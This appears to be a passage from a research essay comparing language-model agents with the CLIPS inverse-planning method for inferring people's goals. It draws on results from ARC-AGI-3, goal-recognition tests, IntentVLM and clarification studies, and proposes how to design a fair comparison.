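In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the system condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups in detail for the previous model at different reasoning levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
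| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory mattered far more than effort. The model did better at the lowest effort setting with the adapted setup than at the highest without it. Memory would probably also matter more for inferring what a person wants, because the evidence arrives over many minutes. An agent that keeps only notes has to decide which of the person's actions to record before it knows which ones will matter.

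The adapted setup, which gives the agent its best results, is also harder to inspect. The notes are readable, but ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between moves.

Part of the recent progress also comes from the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the same two settings, keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

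Cheaper models are still far behind. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, according to ARC Prize. A household robot that has to respond within a second or two might need such a model. There are signs that this will change, since Faisal reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline.

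### Agents that write their own planners

GPT-6 Astra did well partly by building the kind of model that people had to write by hand for CLIPS. Its notes used a compact notation for each object's position, the game's rules and the moves it planned. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize observed it building a custom set of tools for each game.

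An end-to-end agent that can write a maze solver could run it once for each gem and compare the results with the route someone is taking. That would be inverse planning, with a world model and planner that nobody had to build in advance, so the difference between an end-to-end agent and a planner isn't always clear. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether an agent would do this unprompted, because its games contain no person whose goal the agent has to infer.

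The player has to infer each game's goal, but this is a different problem from inferring what a person wants. A game's goal never changes, and the player can test a guess by acting on it and seeing whether the level ends. Guessing at what a person wants takes up their time, and they may change their mind or put up with the wrong result. ARC Prize also points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

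### Completing a task that someone has specified

Language models can now control a humanoid robot, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

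In the humanoid test, the task is clear but hard to carry out. The CLIPS domains don't include this difficulty, because a robot that decides to pick up a fork always succeeds.

A success rate therefore reveals little about how well an agent infers intent. If an assistant succeeds only when it has the right goal and then carries it out properly,

P(success) = P(right goal) × P(success | right goal)

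With an execution rate of 0.61, a robot that always inferred the right goal would succeed 61% of the time, and one that inferred it 90% of the time would succeed 55% of the time. That difference is small enough to miss in a test with 100 episodes. Real robots can also fail when they know the goal. In the joystick study by Fu and colleagues, users told a robot policy the goal in words, and it succeeded only about 67% of the time on unfamiliar tasks.

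### Recognising someone else's goal

The tests by Gusmão and colleagues are closer to what CLIPS does, because the model has to infer someone else's goal from their actions. The researchers gave four language models the same problems as the landmark method, which counts how many of a goal's essential steps the person has completed. Each prompt contained the PDDL rules, the starting situation, the possible goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and return the highest-scoring goal, or all of them if there was a tie.

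GPT-OSS-20B is a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 was the company's frontier model at the time. For each method, the table shows how often the returned goals included the true goal and how often a robot would be right if it picked one of the returned goals at random.

| Actions observed | Measure | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | True goal returned | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
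| 10% | Random pick right | 39.4% | 27.6% | 14.9% | 16.4% |
| 50% | True goal returned | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 50% | Random pick right | 63.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 22.6% |
| 100% | True goal returned | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |
| 100% | Random pick right | 89.1% | 94.2% | 66.3% | 32.1% |

The first measure is the standard definition of accuracy in this field, but it rewards answers that list many goals. A program that returned every goal on the list would score 100% without using the evidence. The second measure, which Gusmão and colleagues call precision, divides the credit for a right answer by the number of goals returned.

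The choice of measure changes which method looks better. Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS included the true goal much more often than the landmark method, but it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. A robot that had to commit to one goal would do better with the landmark method. Given all the actions, the landmark method included the true goal slightly more often, while GPT-OSS was better at leaving out wrong goals.

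GPT-5.4 did poorly with little evidence. A random pick from its answers was right 14.9% of the time, compared with roughly 10% for a random pick from the full list of goals. GPT-4o included the true goal in its answers no more often with complete evidence than with a tenth of it. It seems to have relied mainly on which goals looked plausible initially, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list.

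The results with few observations are probably a little unfair to the language models. The observed actions were a random sample from the whole plan, so the first action in the prompt might have been the eighth one the person took. An assistant that watched the person from the beginning wouldn't have these gaps. The prompt didn't mention that actions could be missing, and some models identified that the sequence broke the rules but couldn't explain it. In one such case, GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score, which counts as accurate under the first measure. Qwen 3.5-9B, the fourth model, sometimes declared the sequence impossible and gave no answer.

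When the model is given every action, it has little left to infer about the person. It can usually find the goal by working out where everything ends up and checking which goal is now true. GPT-5.4 sometimes made mistakes in this tracking. In one problem, it described a stack of ten blocks incorrectly even though it had all the actions.

Keeping track of the effects of actions was harder in long plans. In the dock-robot problems, where complete plans averaged 52 actions, GPT-5.4 included the true goal only 53.6% of the time, while GPT-OSS and the landmark method both reached 92.9%. On the small campus problems, which had about five actions and two possible goals, GPT-5.4 got every answer right. An agent that can run code could easily avoid these errors by writing a short program that applies the actions in order and outputs the final state.

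### Why the smaller model did better

GPT-OSS surprisingly beat OpenAI's frontier model at every level of evidence, despite having only 20 billion parameters. The likely reason is the answer format. Gusmão and colleagues required models to give their scores before their explanation, so that the explanation couldn't influence the scores.

A model can still reason privately before it starts the answer, and the token counts suggest that GPT-OSS did this far more than GPT-5.4.

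| Model | Average output tokens per problem |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 to 1,200 |
| GPT-OSS | 6,800 to 11,200 |

GPT-4o does no private reasoning, so its 900 tokens are roughly what the answer itself requires. GPT-5.4 used only slightly more, so it probably chose most of its scores with very little reasoning, whereas GPT-OSS worked through the problem first. GPT-5.4's 78.5% therefore likely underestimates what the model could do with time to reason, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether explaining first would improve the scores.

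The study also used familiar problems with ordinary names. Earlier research had found that language models do much worse on planning tasks when meaningless words replace ones such as "truck" and "package". The researchers suggest repeating their test with meaningless words to see whether GPT-OSS was reasoning about the actions or recognising a familiar kind of story. The model improved steadily as evidence accumulated, which makes recognition a less likely explanation, because a model that relied only on familiarity would give much the same answer throughout.

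Even the best result here covers only part of what CLIPS does. The models had a complete list of goals and an error-free record of the actions, and the person never spoke.

### Naming an intention from video

An assistant in a real kitchen would have to infer intent from what it sees. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to answer questions about people's intentions in videos. One model takes the video and generates possible intentions, and a second, smaller model selects from the top five. Both are versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model for text, images and video.

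The main test was IntentQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each. One question is why a man is pointing at a screen, and the right answer is that he wants a child to look at it.

| Method | Correct answers on IntentQA |
|---|---|
| IntentVLM | 85.2% |
| People | 78.5% |
| Best earlier system | 57.6% |
| GPT without the video | 51.6% |

IntentVLM beat people here by choosing among answers supplied with the questions, using only its second model. The last row shows how much those answers can help. An older GPT model got more than half the questions right without any visual input, compared with 20% for random guessing. IntentVLM was also trained on other questions from the same collection, so it could have learned what right answers tend to look like. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that supplied options allow such shortcuts.

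With the options removed, both models had to work together, and the results were much weaker. The table compares the system's answers with the reference answers. ROUGE-1 measures how many words they share, and the similarity score compares their meanings using numerical representations of the sentences.

| Method, with no options supplied | ROUGE-1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, no extra training | 19.8 | 41.0 |
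| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained to answer directly | 13.2 | 35.9 |
| IntentVLM, both stages | 19.2 | 34.7 |

The two-stage method did better on word overlap than the model trained to answer directly. But on these test questions it was no better than the same small model with no extra training, and it did worse on the similarity score. On a second set of questions, it scored slightly higher on word overlap, 21.1 to 19.7.

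Word overlap is a crude measure. If the reference answer is "to make tea" and the system answers "heating water for a hot drink", the two share no words, although a helper could act on either. Fewer than four-fifths of the answers may therefore have been wrong, but the low scores still mean that the 85% can't be used as a measure of how well the system infers intentions on its own. Ma and colleagues saw a similar gap in their quiz experiment when they took away the supplied answers.

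### Knowing when to ask

An end-to-end agent can make up for weak inference by asking for clarification, if it recognises that a request is unclear. Three leading models from 2025 were poor at this in a block-stacking experiment by Bila and colleagues. Better prompts can help. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in the CLIPS mazes after Saad and colleagues added norms of cooperative conversation to its instructions.

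Overall success rates can hide bad judgment about when to ask for clarification. Suppose 20 of a person's 100 requests are ambiguous. One agent never asks and guesses right on half of the ambiguous ones. Another asks about every request. A third asks only about the ambiguous ones.

| Agent | Requests completed correctly | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 90 | 0 |
| Always asks | 100 | 100 |
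| Asks when the request is ambiguous | 100 | 20 |

The first agent scores 90% overall but does no better than a coin toss when the person's intention is unclear. The second has a perfect score but asks too many questions to be practical. A useful test has to include both clear and ambiguous requests, and report mistakes and questions separately for each kind.

Evaluations should also vary how much harm a mistake would do. If someone asks an agent to "clean up the old files", it can safely guess which folder they mean if it is only listing the files, but it should ask before deleting any. An agent that asks equally often in both cases is responding to the wording of the request and ignoring the possible harm.

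### What a fair comparison would hold equal

These agents are hard to compare with CLIPS because small differences in test conditions can affect the results more than the method does. Many results so far depended partly on what a system could see or remember, whether it had answers to choose from, how long it could reason and whether it could ask questions. For example, GPT-4V had one image of the maze, while CLIPS had a symbolic description.

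A fair test would give both systems the same text description of the maze, the same record of actions and the same instruction, and would give the list of goals to both or neither. The agent could think before answering and would keep its reasoning between steps. CLIPS can't ask questions, so the main comparison would have to forbid them. A second comparison could let any system that can ask questions do so.

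The mazes would have to be new, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues released their problems with the code for CLIPS, and a model from late 2026 may have been trained on them. Researchers could generate hundreds of mazes with the same rules, which would also make the results more precise. With only 30 problems, a system that is right 74% of the time has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

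Both systems also need to be scored the same way. CLIPS reports the average probability it gave to the true goal, while Gusmão and colleagues report whether the true goal was in the set a model returned. Their models scored every goal, so the same answers could also yield an average probability. But an average can hide dangerous errors. An assistant that gives the true goal a probability of 0.7 in every problem has the same average as one that gives it 1.0 in seven problems out of ten and zero in the other three. The second assistant would confidently help with the wrong goal in those three. Averaging the squared shortfall from 1 separates them, giving errors of 0.09 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

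The choice of partner can favour either inverse planning or end-to-end agents. The near-optimal simulated person in the CLIPS tests favoured CLIPS. A person simulated by a language model would probably speak and act in ways that another language model could easily predict. Real people are the only neutral choice, and they would have to speak in their own words and carry out the task themselves.

The comparison should account for time and money because an assistant has to keep up with the person. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 for the whole set of games, according to ARC Prize, while the goal-recognition problems cost one or two cents each with OpenAI's commercial models. Researchers could limit the time and money available for each decision without restricting how each system uses them.

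To find out which approach scales, researchers would also have to make the problems larger. They could increase the number of goals from four to 40 and then 400, lengthen the tasks from ten actions to 100, and change the rules so that familiar patterns no longer help, as LIRAS did with its reusable keys. Adding a third system, the same end-to-end agent with a planner it can call at any time, would make the results easier to interpret. If the agent does equally well with and without the planner as the problems grow, the planner isn't contributing much. If the planner helps only when the rules are unfamiliar, the agent on its own was probably relying on what people usually do.
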